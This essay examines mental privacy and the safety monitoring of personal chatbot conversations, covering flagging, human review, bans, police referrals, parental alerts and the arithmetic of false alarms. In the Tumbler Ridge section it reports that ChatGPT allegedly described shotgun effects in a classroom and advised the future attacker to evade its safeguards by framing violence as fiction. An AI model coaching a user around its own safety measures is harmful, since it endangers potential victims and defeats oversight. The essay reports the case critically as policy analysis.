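# Mental Privacy and the Safety Monitoring of Intimate AI Conversations

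## Why does safety monitoring of private chatbot conversations raise a question of mental privacy?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on computers controlled by the company that offers them, so this company, the provider, receives every message and normally keeps a log of the conversation. Providers scan conversations for signs of danger, such as a plan for suicide or a threat to kill someone. Their staff or contractors read some of the flagged material, and the provider may then restrict the user's account or, in a small number of cases, report the user to the police. Safety monitoring is this whole practice, from the automated scan to any action that follows.

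Safety monitoring of chatbot conversations raises a harder question of mental privacy than scanning email for viruses does, because of what people write to chatbots. Mental privacy is a person's control over others' access to their thoughts, feelings and other mental states. Discussion of it has mostly concerned devices that read signals from the brain. Reading a chat log doesn't involve reading anyone's brain, but if someone has written about what they are ashamed of, or whether they want to go on living, the log gives its reader much of the information such a device would be used to find, already in words.

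### What people confide, and how many of them do

Estimates of how many people take emotional matters to a chatbot range from about one in ten to one in three, largely because researchers have counted different groups. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a February 2026 survey of all US adults, including those who don't use chatbots. The rate is twice as high among the youngest adults, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The high figure comes from Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026), which covers only adults who already use generative AI and includes coping advice and other mental health help as well as emotional support. Nearly a third of these adults used AI in this way, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

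A third survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the figure at 27% of adult internet users in the United States, but this includes people who used a chatbot only for amusement. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings or things on their mind, or about 9% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's one in ten. The more telling finding for mental privacy is that 39% of the group, again roughly one adult internet user in ten, had told AI things they would not tell other people.

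Counts of messages give smaller shares than surveys do. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises the company's 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations. Gizmodo reported that about 2% of the messages came from people using the chatbot as a therapist or friend. This is consistent with the surveys, since someone who asks forty-nine questions about spreadsheets and one about their marriage has a personal share of 2%. At the daily volume given in the title of United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 2% is about 50 million messages a day.

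*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations and relationships 12%, but careers made up 26% and personal finance 11%, so a good part of them were not especially intimate. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

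The most serious disclosures come from a small share of ChatGPT users, but that share amounts to many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the totals at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the rates have held, about 1.8 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers are uncertain, because OpenAI called its estimates an initial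 analysis of something hard to measure, and it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked respondents what they tell AI and nobody else. Their answers included miscarriages, spousal abuse, infidelity, debts, sexual orientation and a son's death. Many other answers were trivial, such as asking for recipes for dishes the person pretends to be good at making. Several respondents declined to answer, and one asked, "then why would I tell you?" One respondent wrote that they express "horrible ideas" to AI because actual people would think them dangerous. Another, who has bipolar II disorder, tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from family to avoid causing worry and from a therapist for fear of being forced into hospital.

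Cost and embarrassment lead some people to use AI for health information. Among Americans who had recently done so, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% could not pay and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*.

### Who hears, who keeps a record, who owes silence

People had other outlets for their private thoughts before chatbots existed. Four of these are useful comparisons, and they differ in who receives the words, who keeps them and who must treat them as confidential.

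| | Who hears | Who keeps a record | Who owes silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Nobody, unless someone finds it | The writer | Nobody, since there is no listener |
| Friend | The friend | Usually only the friend's memory | The friend, out of loyalty |
| Therapist | The therapist | The therapist, in case notes | The therapist, by law and professional rules, with exceptions for danger |
| Search engine | Software, though staff may have access | The company | The company, as far as its own policy and privacy law require |
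| Chatbot | Software, and sometimes human reviewers | The provider | The provider, as far as its own policy and privacy law require |

Using a chatbot can feel like writing a diary because no other person is in the room, and the replies read like those of an attentive friend or therapist. But the company running the chatbot has records and duties similar to those of a search company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, compares the detail in a single chat thread to what people once locked away in a handwritten diary, but it argues for the same legal protection for chat logs as for emails and search prompts, which is that the government needs a warrant to get them. It also notes that US police have obtained "keyword" warrants, which order a search company to identify everyone who typed a particular phrase, a kind of search that can't be done on paper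 diaries kept at home.

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot replies and invites the user to say more. Someone might type three words about a symptom into a search box and then tell a chatbot the whole story behind it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies and interfaces of five services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and found nothing resembling professional secrecy at any of them. Each provider reserves the right to have humans read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Conversations that a human has reviewed can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. The study used documents from February 2026 and did not audit the companies' practices, so it shows what their policies allow but not how often the companies read or keep conversations.

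Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Seven believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered their chats. It generally does not, because it binds health care providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. The sample was small and recruited online, so it doesn't show how common this mistake is. In the Elon survey, 73% of companion users said they are open and honest with AI, but only 31% had a lot of trust that their chats are private. At least four in ten are therefore open with AI without having a lot of trust that their chats are private.

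### Privacy, confidentiality, privilege and the chilling effect

The word "private" covers several protections, and a person can have one without the others, so it is not enough to say that chats are or are not private.

A woman has stopped loving her husband and has told no one. Her mental privacy lies in deciding who learns of it. If she tells a therapist, the therapist has a duty of confidentiality, which means not passing on what she said, including to her husband. If the couple divorce and the husband's lawyer wants the therapist to testify, she may be able to invoke evidentiary privilege, a rule that lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings. If she opens a chatbot to ask how to leave him, but closes it without asking because she has heard that others might read her messages, she has experienced a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful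 speech, reading or disclosure because they fear surveillance or punishment.

A friend who has promised silence owes confidentiality, at least morally, but a court can generally order the friend to testify, so the conversation is confidential but not privileged. A reviewer at a chatbot company who reads the woman's messages and never mentions them to anyone has kept them confidential, but a stranger she did not choose now knows her thoughts. Privilege would not prevent this, because it governs what can be brought into a legal proceeding, not what a company does with its own logs.

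The chilling effect depends on what users believe about monitoring. People may hold back in a conversation that nobody would ever have read. The seven interviewees who mistakenly believed that HIPAA protected them had a reason to speak freely. A provider could therefore reduce the chilling effect by keeping users ignorant of monitoring, but this would not improve their mental privacy.

People share their thoughts with particular recipients. Someone who tells a therapist something has not told their employer, and a person who writes to a chatbot may have meant no human to read it. This is a reply to the objection that mental privacy is beside the point once someone has sent a thought to a chatbot. How far the reply succeeds depends partly on what the user understood at the time, which the interviews suggest varies a good deal.

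### Four acts inside one practice

"Monitoring" runs together four things that a provider can do separately.

Safety monitoring typically uses a classifier to scan conversations. A classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as threats of violence. This can be done without a person reading the messages. United Nations University describes an OpenAI usage study in which no human read them. AI models sorted the messages after personal information was removed, and researchers could retrieve results only for groups of 100 or more users. A safety scan cannot be quite as reassuring, because its purpose is to single out individual conversations. Some people will say that no privacy is lost until a person learns something from the conversation, while others will answer that the score determines whose messages a stranger reads next.

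For many users, having a person read the conversation changes what it was. One of the Elon respondents explained that they open up because "AI is not people so it's easier", but a human reviewer is a person. The argument that no human sees the text may well justify the automated scan, but it doesn't justify human review.

The company might suspend the account or do something much milder. OpenAI, for example, has sent sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, which a machine can do without any human reading them. A provider has an ordinary claim to decide how its own service behaves. But some people would lose more than a tool if their accounts were suspended. In one survey, 24% of companion users told the Elon researchers that they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot".

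Monitoring can also lead a company to tell someone outside it about a user. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact. A user who names a sister has some say in who might be told. Users have no such say in a referral, which is a provider's own decision to report a user to the police and can lead to arrest. Referral also differs from handing over records under a warrant, where a judge makes the decision and the company complies.

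So the four acts may each need their own justification. Someone could consistently accept scanning and automatic offers of a helpline, accept human reading only when a life seems to be in danger, and reject referral to the police.

### Lives, and a place without consequences

Monitoring can save lives. People tell chatbots about plans they have told nobody else, so the provider may be the only one able to notice. The respondent with bipolar disorder had hidden things from both family and therapist, and if that person's thoughts of suicide ever became a plan, the chat log might hold the only sign of it. Most of us would expect a friend who heard such a thing to act, and it is hard to see why a large company should do less. With so many users, even a low success rate could save many lives. If monitoring prevented one death for every 10,000 of the 1.8 million people estimated above, an invented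 rate, it would save 180 lives among one week's users. The actual rate depends on whether the scan finds the right people and whether the help that follows does them any good, neither of which can be inferred from the number of users.

People may also need one place to say things without consequences. The same respondent confided in the chatbot because, unlike the therapist, it seemed to have no power to put anyone in hospital. Another described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". If the provider can intervene as a therapist can, people like these may stop telling the chatbot too, and then nobody will know. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality already leads users to censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses, though how many do so is an empirical question. People also have vengeful or shameful thoughts that they will never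 act on, and writing them down can be a way of being done with them. Part of the objection would therefore remain even if monitoring changed nothing that users wrote, because a stranger would sometimes be reading what the writer meant no one to read.

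## What happens when a conversation is flagged?

Most scanned conversations go no further. Among large providers, OpenAI has published the most detailed description of what happens to the rest, in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026). It contains no figures and is OpenAI's account of its own practice, but it is clear enough to follow one message through each step. Suppose a man who has just lost his job tells ChatGPT late one night that he keeps thinking about waiting for his old manager in the car park.

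### One message, step by step

ChatGPT answers him first. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, but to discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons, without operational detail. So ChatGPT should be willing to talk about his anger but not to help him work out when the manager leaves the building. OpenAI also trains it to notice warning signs that become clear only over time. The remark about the car park, for example, would be more worrying if the man had asked last week how to get a gun. If he had written about killing himself, ChatGPT would have given him a local crisis line and encouraged him to contact a professional or someone he trusts.

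Software can penalize a user before any person has read the conversation. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. OpenAI may also pause the account if this happens several times, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). The company planned to start introducing its new safeguards within weeks. A user could therefore lose a conversation over a preoccupation, even with no plan to act on it.

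Automated systems examine what users write and how they use their accounts. Some of OpenAI's tools are classifiers, and others are reasoning models, which are language models that work through a question in steps before answering and can consider a sentence in context. The company also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, and blocklists of things it has already decided to stop. These two methods only find material catalogued in advance, so they would be of little use on the man's remark. A classifier or a reasoning model has to estimate what he means, and OpenAI has to choose how strong the signal must be before the system flags a conversation. The lower this threshold is, the more conversations its staff have to read.

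If the system flags him, trained staff assess the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant patterns in his behaviour over time. OpenAI's reason is that software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. This is a good reason, but it means a careful reviewer learns more about him than a careless one would, perhaps including what he spent the previous hour writing about his marriage. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information, has them work in secure systems and holds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk that his words will spread further.

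The reviewer may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, or pass it on for more detailed review. If the reviewer finds an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the man's access immediately. It may also ban his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal, but OpenAI reviews the appeal itself. Most enforcement goes no further than the company and the user. A ban keeps the man from using OpenAI's product in an attack, but it does much less to protect the manager, because the man still knows where the car park is and OpenAI may no longer see what he is planning.

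Staff investigate a limited number of cases further, rating the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A report can pass through several agencies. In a Brazilian case, OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

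Who else may learn of a conversation depends on its subject and on the user's age.

| What the conversation suggests | What happens in the chat or account | Whom OpenAI may tell |
|---|---|---|
| An adult planning violence | Refusal, and possibly an ended chat, a pause or a ban | The police, if the risk seems imminent and credible |
| An adult planning suicide | Crisis line and encouragement to seek help | A trusted contact, if the user has chosen one |
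| A teenager in acute distress | Crisis line and encouragement to seek help | A parent, if the accounts are linked |
| A teenager breaking the rules on violence | Possibly a ban | A parent, if the accounts are linked, and the police on the same test as for adults |
| Child sexual abuse material | Blocking, and possibly a ban | The US national clearinghouse for such reports, as the law requires |

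### Why threats reach the police and suicidal plans do not

Many users first learned of this system in August 2025, from an OpenAI blog post that was mainly about helping people in crisis. OpenAI wrote that when users planned to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts, and that it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private and it wanted to respect people's privacy.

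Futurism collected angry reactions from people who thought police involvement would make a crisis worse, including the novelist John Darnielle, who remarked, "That'll surely help." Other critics expected the monitoring to expand under public, corporate and government pressure, despite OpenAI's current limits.

OpenAI's reason doesn't fully explain the distinction, because a threat against a manager is typed into the same private window as a suicidal thought. The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. The manager hasn't agreed to it and can't protect himself from a threat he doesn't know about, whereas an adult who is thinking of suicide has told the chatbot about a danger to himself and can be offered help that he is free to refuse. Police officers are also poorly suited to helping many suicidal people, and the fear that they will come could stop someone from writing at all.

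If OpenAI referred just 1% of the estimated 1.8 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, the police would get 18,000 reports in one week. That is about ninety times the 200 or so referrals the company made in a whole quarter.

The distinction still has a drawback. If an adult is about to die and has named no trusted contact, OpenAI's published procedure ends with giving them a crisis line and urging them to call for help. US law doesn't force OpenAI to stop there. The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute that restricts what companies may disclose of their users' messages, has an emergency exception for danger of death or serious injury to "any person", though it is less settled whether the statute covers chatbots at all. Meta has for years asked emergency services to check on Facebook users whose posts suggest that they are about to kill themselves. OpenAI therefore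 chose its rule, and it chose a different one for children. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, failing that, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

### Looser criteria, and a first count

The critics who predicted expansion were partly right. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In April 2026 it wrote that it does notify the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm. It also described its criteria as flexible, because a user may pose a danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. The man in the car park example has named a target and hinted at a place, but he hasn't mentioned a weapon or a day. He probably wouldn't meet a strict test, but under flexible criteria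 the reviewers would decide.

The change between the two statements followed the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police, and it said afterwards that it would refer the same account under its new criteria. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, points out that no Canadian regulator knew of OpenAI's protocols or had the authority to examine them. Canadian authorities have since reached an agreement with the company. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab recommends similar agreements with other providers, so that people with mental health and police expertise help to write the detection rules.

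In a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, or a little over two a day. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, so that is about one referral for every six million of them. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not give the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a total for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

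OpenAI also wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian case, in which the accused man denies guilt. Two examples that the company picked from more than 200 referrals can't show how often a referral prevents anything, or how often it sends the police to someone harmless.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. It will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to dangers, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists what the October post left out, including the number of chats ended, the number of accounts banned or paused, and a definition of the "warning signs" that make ChatGPT more cautious.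 OpenAI has not committed to publishing any of these.

### Telling parents and trusted contacts

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information they need to support the teenager's safety. Even this limited alert discloses a good deal, because a mother who gets one will ask what it was about. Her teenager then has to answer, even if she had a reason not to tell her mother, perhaps because her mother is part of the problem.

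Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, and it is working on an alert for when it pauses an account because the teenager repeatedly discussed violence. Each alert covers something less urgent than the one before. The first was about a child who might be in immediate danger, while the planned one could be about a child with a morbid interest.

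The alerts also miss cases. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to show that parents can't treat the lack of an alert as reassurance. The advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed in five areas of the group's own tests, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

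OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals such as their behaviour to decide who gets the teenage version, so protecting teenagers' conversations means drawing inferences about everyone. An adult it mistakes for a teenager has to prove their age to Persona, an outside age-verification company, to be treated as an adult. OpenAI has published no figures on how often this happens.

For adults, a trusted contact takes the place of the linked parent. Because the user picks this person in advance, this is the kind of notice most compatible with mental privacy. But people are unlikely to use this option if they have nobody to name or came to the chatbot to avoid telling anyone they know.

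### Reports the law requires

OpenAI decides for itself whether to refer conversations flagged for violence to the police, but US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. Providers send these reports to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to police forces. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, though most large ones do.

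OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, about 700 a day. That is over 300 times the daily rate of violence referrals in the following quarter. So if "reporting users to the police" includes these reports, nearly all of it concerns abuse material and has little to do with confessions of anger or despair. The two kinds of report also pose different problems for reviewers. Where hash-matching applies, they can check an image against known files, but they have no comparable catalogue of sentences that precede a murder.

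Text and newly made images are harder to judge, and OpenAI is expanding its work on both. In November 2026 it released a detection tool, along with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour in the chat and point people towards help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. These interventions matter for people who are troubled by their own attractions but have not acted on them. They have strong reasons both to confide in a machine and to fear that it will report them.

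### Other providers

Other companies have published less about how a flagged conversation reaches the police, but they have made some different choices. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations with Claude and displays a banner offering a helpline, without needing a human to read the conversation. When it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it directed them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Under OpenAI's October 2026 rule, by contrast, ChatGPT can end a chat because the user seems fixated on harming someone. Ending the chat avoids reinforcing the fixation, while continuing it means the AI can still suggest help. Neither company has published evidence on which approach works better.

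Google's privacy policy allows it to share users' information if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect users or the public from harm, as the law permits. This is broad enough to cover a referral, but the policy doesn't specify what would lead to one for a Gemini user. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI characters. Parents would get this information routinely, not only in an emergency, so this is a wider disclosure than OpenAI's alerts.

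Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, offered parents a weekly email showing how long a teenager spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they wrote, before it barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. According to Brinsa, a would-be buyer is willing to pay $10 million for the app and its chat logs, provided that the logs can be transferred without new consent from users. Users have less reason to rely on a company's promise of confidentiality if their records can be sold along with the company.

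In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared what four US and Chinese companies say about user safety in their terms of use with what they say in technical documents. They then asked older and newer models from each company the same five questions about its safety practices. These companies also differed in their approaches to designing chatbots and to their obligations to users. The researchers acknowledge that four companies are not a representative sample. A chatbot's answers are also weak evidence of what its maker does, since the model may have no reliable information about the company's practices, but they do show the answers a worried user would get by asking.

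### What the companies do not publish

Even a user who read every policy in full would be unable to work out the chance that a stranger will read a given conversation, or that the stranger will misjudge it. The large providers don't publish:

- the thresholds at which their systems flag a conversation;
- how often flags, bans and referrals turn out to be mistaken;
- how many conversations their staff and contractors read;
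- how long they keep a flagged conversation that a reviewer has cleared.

Companies can fairly argue for keeping thresholds secret, because someone planning an attack could use them to avoid being flagged. That argument doesn't extend to the other items, since an attacker gains nothing from learning that reviewers read 10,000 conversations last month or that nine in ten were harmless.

Anthropic comes closest to publishing an error rate, as it reports how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. But successful appeals only include mistakes that somebody noticed and contested. People whose conversations a reviewer read and then dismissed normally have no way of finding out, so they don't appeal. Anthropic keeps conversations that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, and Google keeps Gemini conversations that humans have reviewed for up to three. Neither company has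 set out a shorter period for false alarms.

Legislators have started to ask for more disclosure. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that a lack of public information and data has delayed interventions, and that companies have not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes requiring providers to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on when they escalate signs of violence, with privacy protections and no general duty to monitor. California now requires companies that offer companion chatbots to children to document their risk assessments and publish a child safety policy, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. Under an earlier California law, companion chatbot operators must also report each year, starting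 in July 2027, how many times they directed users to crisis services. That figure will not show how often a person read what a user had written.

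## How well does monitoring tell danger from confession?

Providers probably get many of their most serious judgements wrong, but no large provider publishes the figures needed to check. Someone who means to kill can type the same sentence as someone who is angry, joking or frightened by their own thoughts, and far more people mean no harm. Most of the American undergraduates Kenrick and Sheets surveyed for *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993) had imagined killing somebody. A few hard cases have become public.

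### Four conversations

The best-known mistake is a failure to alert the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police, then banned it without making a referral. In February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people, five of them pupils at the local secondary school. Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

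Her letter also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. So monitoring failed twice, first when reviewers judged one account not dangerous enough, and again when the system meant to catch returning banned users missed the other.

O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the first account under its new, looser criteria. She wrote that outside experts had begun helping to revise the criteria several months earlier, so that work would have started before the attack. The letter's commitments don't include re-examining accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the older criteria.

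In September 2026 the US magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) says the chatbot reportedly gave a vivid description of what a shotgun would do in a classroom, and advised the attacker to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Follman's version for Canadian readers, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026), quotes the chatbot as writing "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." The magazine did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *'Horrifying'*, 2026), so these quotations need some caution. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*), which may let outsiders check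 the quotations.

If the reports are accurate, they describe a serious problem for monitoring. Novelists often write violent scenes with chatbots, and reviewers have to allow it. In this case, the chatbot itself was apparently teaching a user to disguise a plan as fiction.

It's uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker, as Mother Jones (2026) had reported in April. The chats might have led the police to act, or the police might have recorded them without acting.

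In the other three cases the company did call the police. At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's". About twenty hours later she wrote, "This is 100% last chance I'm done," and mentioned a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) takes the wording and times from the arrest report. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its human reviewers reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she described using AI like a "diary". The court set her arraignment for November 2 (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*).

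Most reviewers would probably have made the same referral, since she had named a target and claimed to have a weapon. But the diary explanation is not absurd, because people do write in diaries that they will kill someone. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's staff could read her chats. The Florida statute covers threats sent in a way that another person may view, so a provider's practice of reading flagged chats could help turn a private outburst into a crime.

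In the San Francisco case, a Claude user claimed on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested or charged him. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes this chronology from the Standard's reporting. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* places the call in the previous year, but Brinsa's version is more detailed and fits the newspaper's September report better.

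Anthropic told the police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", but according to Common Dreams it gave them no transcripts. The officers therefore had only the company's interpretation of his words, and the company was the alleged target. Withholding the transcript kept the rest of his conversation private but made it harder for the police to recognize a joke. The delay is also odd, because if the staff who read the message on Friday believed it, waiting until Tuesday was dangerous. Brinsa notes that guards stopped another man in Anthropic's lobby days later, after he said that an executive would be killed, so the company had reason to take threats seriously.

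A 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, talked to ChatGPT for about two months. He asked about the effects of poisons and wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son, but the person had refused because the son was a child. He also asked where his urge to kill people came from and said that he liked seeing others suffer. OpenAI told the FBI, and the report reached the state police on June 16, 2026. They arrested him three days later, one day before they believed he planned to act. Diniz saw some of the messages and reconstructed these dates in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026).

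A court released him on August 13, after 54 days, because the police had still not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. The release didn't clear him, and the court made him wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. Rijo reports that his lawyer denies guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a good deal, because a man who answers a chatbot's leading questions has shown less initiative than one who raises every subject himself.

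The farmer's messages include both confession and signs of danger. Asking where a desire to kill comes from is close to what someone might ask a therapist. An offer of money for a killing, if it happened, is evidence of a crime, and the police could check it by finding the person who refused.

A fifth case shows how much such checking can add. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in her gym's car park with flowers and a gun. After OpenAI reported him, detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her and concluded that the threat was credible. They arrested him on May 29, 2026 (爱范儿, *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人*, 2026). He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he had never owned the guns he had told ChatGPT about (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성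 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026). So even in the clearest of these referrals, part of what he told the chatbot may have been false, and the threat was credible largely because of his behaviour towards her outside the chat.

These cases can't give an error rate because only some outcomes become news, mainly referrals that lead to an arrest and misses after which people die or sue. For example, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's safety team reviewed a stalker's account, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", and warned nobody named in his logs. Police visits to harmless people usually go unreported, as do visits that prevent a killing.

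### Why a very accurate scan still produces mostly false alarms

Arithmetic can give some idea of the error rate. The figures here are illustrative and don't estimate any company's performance.

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users and 1,000 of them are close to serious violence, a base rate of one in a million. Suppose also that an automated scan catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The scan would flag 900 dangerous users and about 1,000,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be dangerous.

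Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they refer 90% of the correctly flagged users and 1% of the wrongly flagged ones to the police. They would refer 810 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless people, so the positive predictive value, the share of referrals that are correct, would be about 7.5%. The process also misses 190 dangerous users, 100 at the scan and 90 at review.

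The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal before it flags anyone, but it will then miss more dangerous people. In the table, only the scan changes, and the reviewers are equally good in every row. The catch rates in the lower two rows are invented, like the others.

| Threshold | Dangerous users the scan catches | Harmless users it flags | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Share of referrals correct | Dangerous users missed |
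|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% | 190 |
| Stricter | 60% | 0.01% | 540 | 1,000 | 35% | 460 |
| Strictest | 30% | 0.001% | 270 | 100 | 73% | 730 |

The threshold also determines how many people lose privacy without ever hearing from the police. Staff read about a million harmless users' conversations at the loose setting and about 10,000 at the strictest.

The assumption that reviewers refer only 1% of false flags is arguably generous. They see only messages that already look alarming, so they will often refer a joke about buying a rifle. If they referred 5% of false flags instead, the loose setting would produce 50,000 mistaken referrals, and fewer than 2% of all referrals would be correct.

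The assumed base rate matters just as much, and it could easily be too low. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the world's homicide rate at 5.8 per 100,000 people in 2021. At that rate, a billion people would commit roughly 58,000 killings a year. Most killers presumably never mention it to a chatbot, so monitoring would miss them at any threshold. But if 10,000 dangerous users gave some sign instead of 1,000, about 45% of referrals at the loose setting would be correct. Mother Jones reported that only a few attacks had involved chatbots, though specialists in threat assessment said they were seeing more high-risk cases.

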